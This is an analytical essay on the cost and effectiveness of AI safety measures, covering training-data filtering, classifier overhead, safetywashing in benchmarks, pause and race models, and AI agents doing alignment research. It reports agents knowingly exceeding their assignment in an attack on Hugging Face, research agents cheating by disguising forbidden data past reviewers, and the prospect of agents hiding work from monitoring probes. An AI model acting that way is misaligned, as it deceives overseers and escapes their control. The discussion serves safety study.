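Developers can also keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. A program searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and more than 90% of documents contained too few to need further checks. In the full version of the filter, a small AI classifier decided which of the remaining documents to remove. A stricter version removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

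The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They replaced the removed text so that every model trained on the same amount. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology, and in one test format they did no better than chance. The team found no drop in scores on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

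Biologists would notice a loss, however, because much of the knowledge that helps make a weapon also helps make a vaccine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material, since filtered models can still use information supplied in a prompt. But if anyone can download the model, an attacker could supply the information too.

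In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added text instead. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about AI systems that misbehave. They generated millions of documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want, and made these about 1% of the training data for another model with 6.9 billion weights. Then they gave the model questions with two answers, one of which would help an AI system with bad goals, for example by letting it avoid shutdown.

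The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions about situations that the new documents did not cover, it fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorised answers. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without the documents.

Tice and colleagues call the safety tax minimal, but in their results the average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. The model trained on them throughout lost 11 points on each of two tests, one of simple science and one of physical common sense. Each kind of training was run only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. A frontier company would still want to know the cause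 before accepting such a loss.

Adding the documents late also lets a team retry a failed attempt with little extra computing. Each full training run took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The latest version of the technique added only a billion tokens after the rest of the training, which would take about 36 chip-hours if computing time is proportional to the amount of text.

The share of computation that filtering takes depends on how one measures it. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training a model. But the filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 14% of the training run that Tice and colleagues describe. The chips may have been idle for part of that time, because the word search runs on ordinary processors. A developer can reuse the filtered text for many models. Filtering's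 share also shrinks as models grow, because filtering takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the model, while training on that text takes about ten times as much for a model ten times as large.

### Checking conversations as they happen

Engineers can make the same kind of safeguard much more efficient over time. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It also refused an extra 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 of them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* web page describes the increase in refusals as not statistically significant.

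Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how the company cut the cost. They first built a better classifier that read each answer together with the question, but it used 50% more compute than the original system. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, about a third as expensive to run. This checked everything and passed on only suspicious conversations, about 10% of the total. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the two together cost

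1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the calculations Claude has already made while writing its answer. In the team's example for another model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model, so the probe itself adds almost no compute. It sent 5.5% of conversations on to the next stage, which brought the total compute to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous total.

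Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of about 1% for Claude Opus 4. The system cost less to run than the earlier ones and resisted attacks better.

The new system refuses 0.05% of real conversations, about a third fewer than the 0.073% refused by a system of the original type that Cunningham and colleagues also tested. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87% because it compares the new rate with the original 0.38%. The new system refuses slightly more than the two-classifier version, which refused 0.036%.

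A low average refusal rate can also hide a higher rate for some users. At 0.05%, a million conversations would include 500 refusals, and chemists and biologists probably receive more than their share. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. However, some of the 500 refusals may be warranted, because the rate covers all conversations, not just harmless ones.

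### From compute to delay

These overheads are easier to compare with a slowdown once they are in units of time. Suppose a company's compute doubles every *D* months, and a safety technique raises the compute needed for the same work by a fraction *r*. The company can do that work once its compute has grown by a factor of 1 + *r*. This takes *t* months, where

2^(*t*/*D*) = 1 + *r*, so *t* = *D* log₂(1 + *r*).

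The table assumes a doubling time of six months and, for comparison, twelve. Both are illustrations, not measurements.

| Technique | Overhead | Delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Delay if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data, by amount of computation | 0.83% | 2 days | 4 days |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | About 1% | Under 3 days | 5 days |
| InstructGPT's RLHF | 1.6% | 4 days | 9 days |
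| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | 1.8 months | 3.7 months |

A constant compute overhead causes a constant delay, not one that grows each year. A company that always uses 1% more compute stays about three days behind where it would have been. Delays from separate techniques add up, because the techniques multiply compute needs and the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the combined multiplier. Ten techniques that each raised compute needs by 1% would cause a delay of about 26 days.

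The 1.8-month figure is too high for most companies, because classifiers add to the compute needed for serving customers but not for training. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company uses 19% of its compute on customers and 64% on capability research. A 23.7% overhead on the customers' share would raise its total compute needs by 4.5%, equivalent to a delay of about 12 days. If the company instead took all the extra compute from capability research, that research would fall about 19 days behind.

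All this assumes that compute is the bottleneck. If a company is short of good researchers, it may lose more by assigning them to safety than by giving up 1% of its chips. The paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers has 29 authors, and outside testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system. The 1% doesn't include any of that work. Extra chips also can't shorten a test that has to run for two weeks. Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks or more, which is longer than most of the delays in the table but has no compute overhead.

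The formula also doesn't convert lost capability into time. To do that, researchers would have to find out, for example, how much extra training it takes to recover the four points that Tice and colleagues' model lost. The delay would be trivial if a little more training were enough, but much longer if the new documents interfered with something the model needed.

### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

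A low tax is good only if the technique makes the model safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety tests can show that. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chatbot models on 12 capability tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine these into one capability score for each model that captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable model always scores as safer, and −100% that it always scores as less safe.

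| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It writes answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike when making decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
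| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge related to biological weapons | −88% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA track capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they studied track capability too closely. A company could improve its scores on those tests just by training a larger model.

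This casts some doubt on the alignment bonuses of 2022. Both Ouyang and Bai reported better scores on TruthfulQA as a benefit of RLHF. If that test mainly measures capability, it is unsurprising that the same training raised other capability scores, and the result is little evidence of how much capability is lost by making a model safer. But both teams compared models of the same size before and after training, and a pattern across 26 different models does not prove that a particular model became more truthful only because it became more capable.

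The evidence for a low tax in *Deep Ignorance* is more convincing. O'Brien and colleagues used versions of the WMDP biosecurity test, on which more capable models usually look less safe, so greater capability could not have produced their result. A model that was bad at everything would also have looked safe on that test, but the results on general tests rule this out.

Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier and included no tests of whether an AI agent stays within its assigned task. They also found it hard to guess in advance which safety tests would correlate with capability, so newer tests need to be checked for this too. The two-answer questions that Tice and colleagues used are an obvious candidate.

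### Whether cheap techniques add up to cheap safety

The evidence partly supports an argument that opponents of a slowdown might make, that companies can be safe without losing time if 1% more compute provides good protection. A law requiring frontier companies to screen conversations about weapons would probably delay them by days, so the added compute and time are a poor reason to leave such a safeguard out. But this doesn't show that the available safeguards are enough.

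Most of these safety techniques are meant to stop a model from helping a malicious person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face instead knowingly exceeded their assignment, which a classifier that looks for questions about nerve gas is not designed to detect. Tice and colleagues' technique comes closer to addressing this problem, but they tested it on small models that could only choose between two written answers. They warn developers not to assume that it makes a system safe by itself.

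The techniques in use also probably have a lower alignment tax than the ones developers will eventually need. Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies may not adopt a technique with a high tax. If companies keep only the low-tax techniques, the average tax of what they use will be low even if adequate safety requires high-tax ones.

Combining low-overhead techniques might help. Suppose five safeguards each add 1% overhead and each stops half of all dangerous failures. Together they would add a delay of about 13 days. Only about 3% of failures would get past all five if the safeguards fail independently, but half would if they all miss the same failures. O'Brien and colleagues found an example of shared weakness. Filtering withstood long attempts to retrain the model on dangerous biology, and another technique kept the model from using dangerous information in a prompt. But when an attacker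 both retrained the model and put dangerous information in the prompt, none of the defences they tested worked, alone or together.

Filtering is also hard to use on frontier systems when a dangerous ability is part of what customers want. A company can remove facts about biological viruses because most customers never ask for them. But it can't easily remove the ability to break into computers from a model it sells as an expert programmer, since finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. The same is true of AI research, the ability that most worries supporters of pacing. For these abilities, developers have to control how the model uses what it knows.

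Overhead may keep falling, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, where it shrank by a factor of more than 20 in about a year. But that saving depended on a probe that used little compute and could pick out the few conversations worth a closer look. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a second model as large as the agent. If a probe can select 5.5% of the work for checking, the overhead is 5.5%, or two weeks of delay when compute doubles every six months. If the agent can hide what it is doing from the probe, the second model has to check everything, which would double the compute needed and cause a delay of six months.

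## Whether extra time makes AI safer

Some dangers have no adequate safety technique yet, however much developers spend. If agents learn to hide their work from the software that checks it, researchers will need a better check, and supporters of a slowdown want to give them time to invent one. Amodei thinks this time has become much more valuable since 2023, when people first proposed a pause. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

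He is probably too dismissive of what a pause in 2023 could have achieved. OpenAI and Anthropic did their 2022 experiments with RLHF on models weaker than those of 2023, and companies went on using the technique for much stronger ones. Governments could also have used a pause to hire experts and write rules.

Researchers could partly test his claim about the present by applying the alignment methods developed on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next and counting how many dangerous behaviours the methods still prevent. If most of the protection carried over, a year of research now would help with the models that matter most, but much of that year would be wasted if each generation failed in new ways that the old methods missed.

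### How slowing down can add danger

A slower pace doesn't by itself make AI safer. State hazard is the danger that builds up each month a system of a given capability is in use, because the system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Slowing down adds months, so it increases this danger. Step hazard is the danger that each advance in capability brings, because nobody fully knows the properties of a new model. This danger is the same however quickly developers make the advance.

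Suppose a company builds ten models in ten months and uses each for a month. Each month of use and each new model carries a hazard of 0.5%, so the total is 10%. At half the speed, the company takes 20 months and uses each model for two. Use now contributes 10% and the new models still contribute 5%, for a total of 15%. The slower pace is safer only if the company's researchers use the extra months to cut the average hazard by more than a third.

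Hazards add up in this way, but probabilities do not quite. A total hazard *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of

1 − e^(−*H*),

so the two companies run risks of 9.5% and 13.9%.

### When faster progress lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use state hazard to argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. If *A* is the level of technology and δ(*A*) the yearly hazard at that level, the total hazard is

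∫ δ(*A*) × (years spent at each level) d*A*.

Faster progress shortens the time society spends at each level of technology. If society passes through a dangerous period in five years instead of ten, it faces half the hazard. Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because some hazard then continues forever and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. A world sent back to 1924 might be safer for a while, but it would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

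Faster progress helps only if technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it could, because as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more income for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high.

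This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but a weaker one against pacing AI, because it applies when everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that it may be better to support vaccines and discourage research that helps people engineer pathogens than to change the speed of all research. Pacing AI is also selective, since it slows capability while safety research continues.

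They also give an example in which faster growth is more dangerous. Suppose the hazard in year *t* is the level of technology multiplied by (1 + *t*)^(−2), because safety policies improve over time regardless of technology. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total hazard is 2, and humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and that chance is zero.

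Frontier AI resembles this example if alignment depends mainly on how long researchers have had to think. It is closer to the optimistic case if researchers learn mostly by studying more capable models. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that both matter, since researchers need capable models and enough time to study them.

### How productive safety research has to be

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify this trade-off in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control. The answer depends on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

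In the model, a company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed these get 50%, 5% and 45%. The total doubles every six months. Development starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. If *F* is capability, *v* the speed at which it rises and *S* the stock of safety knowledge, the monthly hazard is

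[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*).

The first term in the brackets is state hazard and the second is step hazard. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion, for the current model and all later ones.

Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1%. The three together may run a hazard of 4.9% a month. The calculation then goes as follows:

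1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. This is 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers therefore have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task at least 17.2 months.
4. The regulator has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.
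5. Since 17.2 is 57% of 30, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the model supposes.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it assumes that the company spends all 30 months on safety research while also developing AI. With weaker research, the regulator would have to give up one of the promises. In Gan's simulations, a rule that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling delays it by 25 months if research productivity is half the assumed value, and by 52 months if it is a quarter.

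If safety research achieves nothing, some forms of pacing raise the chance of catastrophe. Cutting capability research to 7.7% of compute, a version of the AI Futures Project's compute shares, raises it by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their research with models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because the rule causes most of its delay late in development, when the models in use are most dangerous.

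### Learn first, then replay

Gan's main proposal is "learn-then-replay". The company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then develops AI exactly as it would have at full speed, but a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so capability research needs only 12.5% of them instead of 50%. The other 87.5% go to more safety research.

This plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for proceeding at full speed with the assumed productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and receive no services until month 30.

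Milder versions leave customers more, but they depend on more productive research.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Exceeds the ceiling | None | None | 75% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 13% | All | 2% |
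| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5% into safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | About half | 8% |

The strictest version would be hard to finance. A company that served no customers for two and a half years would lose its revenue, yet in the model its compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan lists this fixed growth as a limitation. Investors or a government would have to pay for the chips, and either might lose patience and stop.

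The plan also depends on early lessons staying useful. If half of what researchers learned at the start no longer worked by the end, learn-then-replay would need higher productivity than assumed.

Amodei's argument may also mean that companies should wait for more informative models before they pause. Gan tests this with a simpler 12-month pause, during which customers keep their share of compute and capability research's share goes to safety research. Pausing at the very beginning cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later date does better. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, unless early knowledge also loses half its value. In that case, the best time to pause is about nine months in, which leaves a risk of 27% instead of 30%. The gain from waiting is small, and a company that misjudged the date could pass the most dangerous stage before pausing.

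### One group's judgements

All these percentages follow from guesses by the AI Futures Project. Gan took the 18-month development period, the 75% risk at full speed, the number of companies and the year of permitted delay from the project. The assumed productivity also comes from the project's guess that a system of official safety assessments would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%.

Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive research would have to be to produce such a fall. A month of research at the usual 5% of compute would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has observed this figure; Gan worked it out backwards from an opinion. The minimum of 0.57 is a fraction of it.

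Other forecasters are less pessimistic. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5–10% for the danger from AI. If the risk at full speed were 25% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model's risk would need to be halved only about 3.6 times. At the same speed of learning, this would take 10.5 months, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to 0.35. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous can therefore expect more from a short delay.

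Gan presents the numbers as a worked example, not as estimates. The more reliable result is that strict limits on both risk and delay are compatible only if safety research is productive enough. A regulator who promises both without evidence of this does not know whether both can be met.

### More compute instead of more time

A company can also do more safety research without slowing down if it takes the compute from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking the compute from capability research, which delays new models. The delay gives researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models and the world spends longer with each dangerous model.

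Suppose customers give up services worth about two months of their average use during the 18-month period. Spending most of the extra safety compute early then cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Letting the company slow capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point, as long as customers give up no more service.

This supports the case for safety without delay, but a 51% chance of catastrophe is not safe. The larger reductions in Gan's other paper require a year's delay and a much greater sacrifice from customers.

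Whether compute for safety should come from customers or capability research depends on how much compute customers would get once capability research was finished. In the main scenario, it should come from customers if their share would then rise above 63.5%. Otherwise capability research should contribute too, because customers would lose less if it finished late. The answer also changes if research already uses more than 64% of compute. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on compute went to something other than serving paying customers. A company like that would sacrifice less by slowing capability research than by taking compute from customers.

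### AI agents as alignment researchers

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Researchers can measure whether the research fixes particular faults, and in 2026 they began testing whether AI agents could do it faster than people.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways a weak AI model could train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising an AI system smarter than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

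Their best method also worked on new problems, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. Their second-best method did well in mathematics but made the programming results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company notes that it tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method. Still, the agents had apparently found a method that suited the small models they were working on.

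A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Teams of five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small models with roughly two to seven billion weights. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

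The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods developed against a single test did not carry over well, so the agents needed several tests of each fault.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, paying them $150 an hour for up to eight hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour and overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not see their results and try again, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150. A fairer conclusion is that agents can search through many plausible fixes cheaply.

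In a final test, the team used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of AI can help align the next, though the score covers only the ten faults.

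These experiments support part of Amodei's claim. Current models are useful both as research subjects and for doing research, and safety researchers can now run far more experiments in a month than they could in 2023. But agents also speed up capability research, so they make AI safer only if they speed up safety research at least as much.

Chen and colleagues suspect that AI agents may help alignment research less than capability research. Capability researchers usually get quick, clear feedback, while some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A single three-day trial takes as long as 144 of the half-hour runs in the experiment. More agents can run more trials at once, but they can't make a three-day trial finish sooner. Carlsmith argues more generally that the amount of time still matters even if AI systems do nearly all the alignment work.

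Some of the work may also be impossible to do in parallel. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the question of whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the last. Suppose half of a ten-year programme is work of this kind, which agents cannot speed up, and the other half is experiments that they can run ten times as fast. The programme would still take five and a half years. Amodei's extra year or two would then be only a useful start.

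### Errors that nobody notices

The faults in these experiments were easy to measure, which is partly why the researchers chose them. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about judgements that tests cannot settle. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

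Developers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to betray them, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Such judgments are often wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, and gave up the idea only after later experiments and theory contradicted it. If developers misjudge a powerful AI system, they could discover the mistake only when the system causes a catastrophe.

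Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would expect. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals the purpose of a test to the model being tested.

The evidence is also hard to combine. Five safeguards that all miss the same failures are not much better than one, and neither are five studies that rely on the same false assumption. AI agents that share weights and training data are more likely to share assumptions than a varied group of people, so a thousand studies by these agents may be much weaker evidence than they appear.

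Cheating adds to the problem. AI monitors in Chen and colleagues' experiment found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but some disguised forbidden training data to get it past a reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. In Anthropic's April experiment, one agent ignored the weak teacher because it had found that the most common answer was usually correct.

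The monitors may have missed other cases, because agents are not always good at catching such cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch (2026)* found that research agents could not locate it well enough. It also found that people are still pivotal in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. But *Aligning Autoresearch* studied the creation of new tests, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiment people had already decided which faults to fix and how to measure them.

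If half the danger comes from faults that researchers can measure well, and agents eliminate all of them, the total hazard would fall by half. That is one of the 5.8 halvings Gan's scenario requires. The remaining 4.8 would have to come from work in which errors are hardest to notice. A year or two of extra time would very probably make models better behaved on known tests. Whether it would "greatly" reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on problems about which the 2026 experiments offer little evidence.

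### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Even a productive pause could end badly if companies kept buying chips during it. They could start using all the new chips at once when the pause ended, and capabilities might jump faster than anyone could test them. People call this surplus of unused computing power a compute overhang.

In Gan's scenario, a company has four times as much compute after a 12-month pause, which doubles the speed of its capability research. If it then goes back to working as it did before the pause, it completes 18 months of development in about 11 months. The pause therefore delays the final model by only about five months, and people have less time to respond to each advance.

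*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for avoiding this by moving early. Its two authors did not fully accept the argument but wanted to state the view behind OpenAI's strategy as strongly as they could. Altman had written that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the later stages slower, partly because of "less of a compute overhang". In those stages, researchers have powerful systems to study and governments can see what they need to regulate. So it could be worth reaching AGI sooner to have more time for that work.

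The value of a pause now depends on how much it shortens the later, more critical period and how much more useful that later time would be. One commenter guessed that a six-month pause would shorten the critical period by three months. Another guessed that time in the critical period is ten times as valuable for alignment research. If both guesses are right, the pause is a net loss for alignment research, because it gains six months of ordinary time and loses the equivalent of 30.

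Amodei reasoned similarly about 2023, when he thought there was too little to learn from the models. But if AI has already begun to speed up its own development, as he believes, the critical period may have started. The claim that time is most valuable near the end would then be a reason to slow down now. A third commenter objected that companies cannot simply choose a gradual transition, because the speed of the transition depends mostly on the technology.

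In learn-then-replay, the same accumulation of chips makes development safer. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 50,000 for capability research. After a year's pause, it has 400,000. If a regulator still allows only 50,000 for capability research and lets that number grow no faster than it would have without the pause, development resumes at its old pace, and the company can use the other 350,000 for safety research. An overhang is therefore dangerous mainly when a pause ends and nothing replaces it. To avoid that danger, a limit on capability research has to continue after the pause, and inspectors have to be able to tell capability research from safety research.

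Gan also finds that a sudden catch-up could lower the risk. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the world spends an extra year with a fairly harmless model and then passes more quickly through the dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model in use during the wait is already too dangerous.

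This result assumes that step hazard is strictly proportional to speed, so that ten advances in one month are no more dangerous than ten advances in ten months. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the case where risky experiments are more dangerous when they happen together. That seems more likely for AI, since testers and security teams can handle only so many new models at once. If so, the jump after a pause could easily lose more than the 4.7 points gained from the pause.

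A limit on chips would also not account for improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, then after a year's pause 50,000 chips would do the work that took about 140,000 before it. To keep development at its old pace, the regulator would have to cut capability research from 12.5% of the company's compute to about 4.4%. The right figure would probably be higher, since a pause would also slow work on algorithms, but the regulator would have to estimate that slowdown before deciding how many chips to allow.

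## Whether the cautious lose ground to rivals

A company that slows down alone may be overtaken by its rivals. A limit that binds every company in a country need not change which of them is ahead, but the country itself may be overtaken if its rivals abroad keep going. Economists have modelled this problem in some detail, and the events of late 2026 are a first, imperfect test of it.

### A race that rewards skimping on safety

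*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a simple race model that later papers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster equally bad for everyone.

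Enmity, *e*, is the paper's measure of how much a team minds losing, and it is the same for every team. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. By cutting safety slightly, a team raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ* for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

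*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*),

up to the maximum of 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each one is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where *μ* is 3, so the range of capability is three times what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
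|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |

Knowing rivals' capability is dangerous in this model because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risk to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. With half as much enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk.

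There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can lower the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little.

Armstrong and colleagues argue formally that a lead is valuable because it lets a developer be careful. But in their model each team chooses only once, so no team can slow down, see what a rival does and then respond.

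### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and other preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits forever. Pacing means advancing together exactly at the threshold, which carries no risk.

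A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, *β*. If *λ* summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold, there are three cases:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

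The two limits differ because they come from different comparisons. When both firms race, each gains from its own speed but loses some of that gain to the other's, so racing together is worth (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to each. A firm that slows down while its rival races regardless gives up the full (1 − *g*)*α*. In the middle case, both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

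In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.9, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. A leader that slows to the safe pace until its rival catches up and then has to resume racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. This small loss is enough to make a profit-seeking leader refuse to slow down.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing, but better safety research may not end a race by itself. If danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as development. The leading firm then pulls away from the threshold slowly, so racing becomes less dangerous as well as less profitable. If danger instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, both limits fall towards zero as *g* approaches 1, and racing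 stops being an equilibrium.

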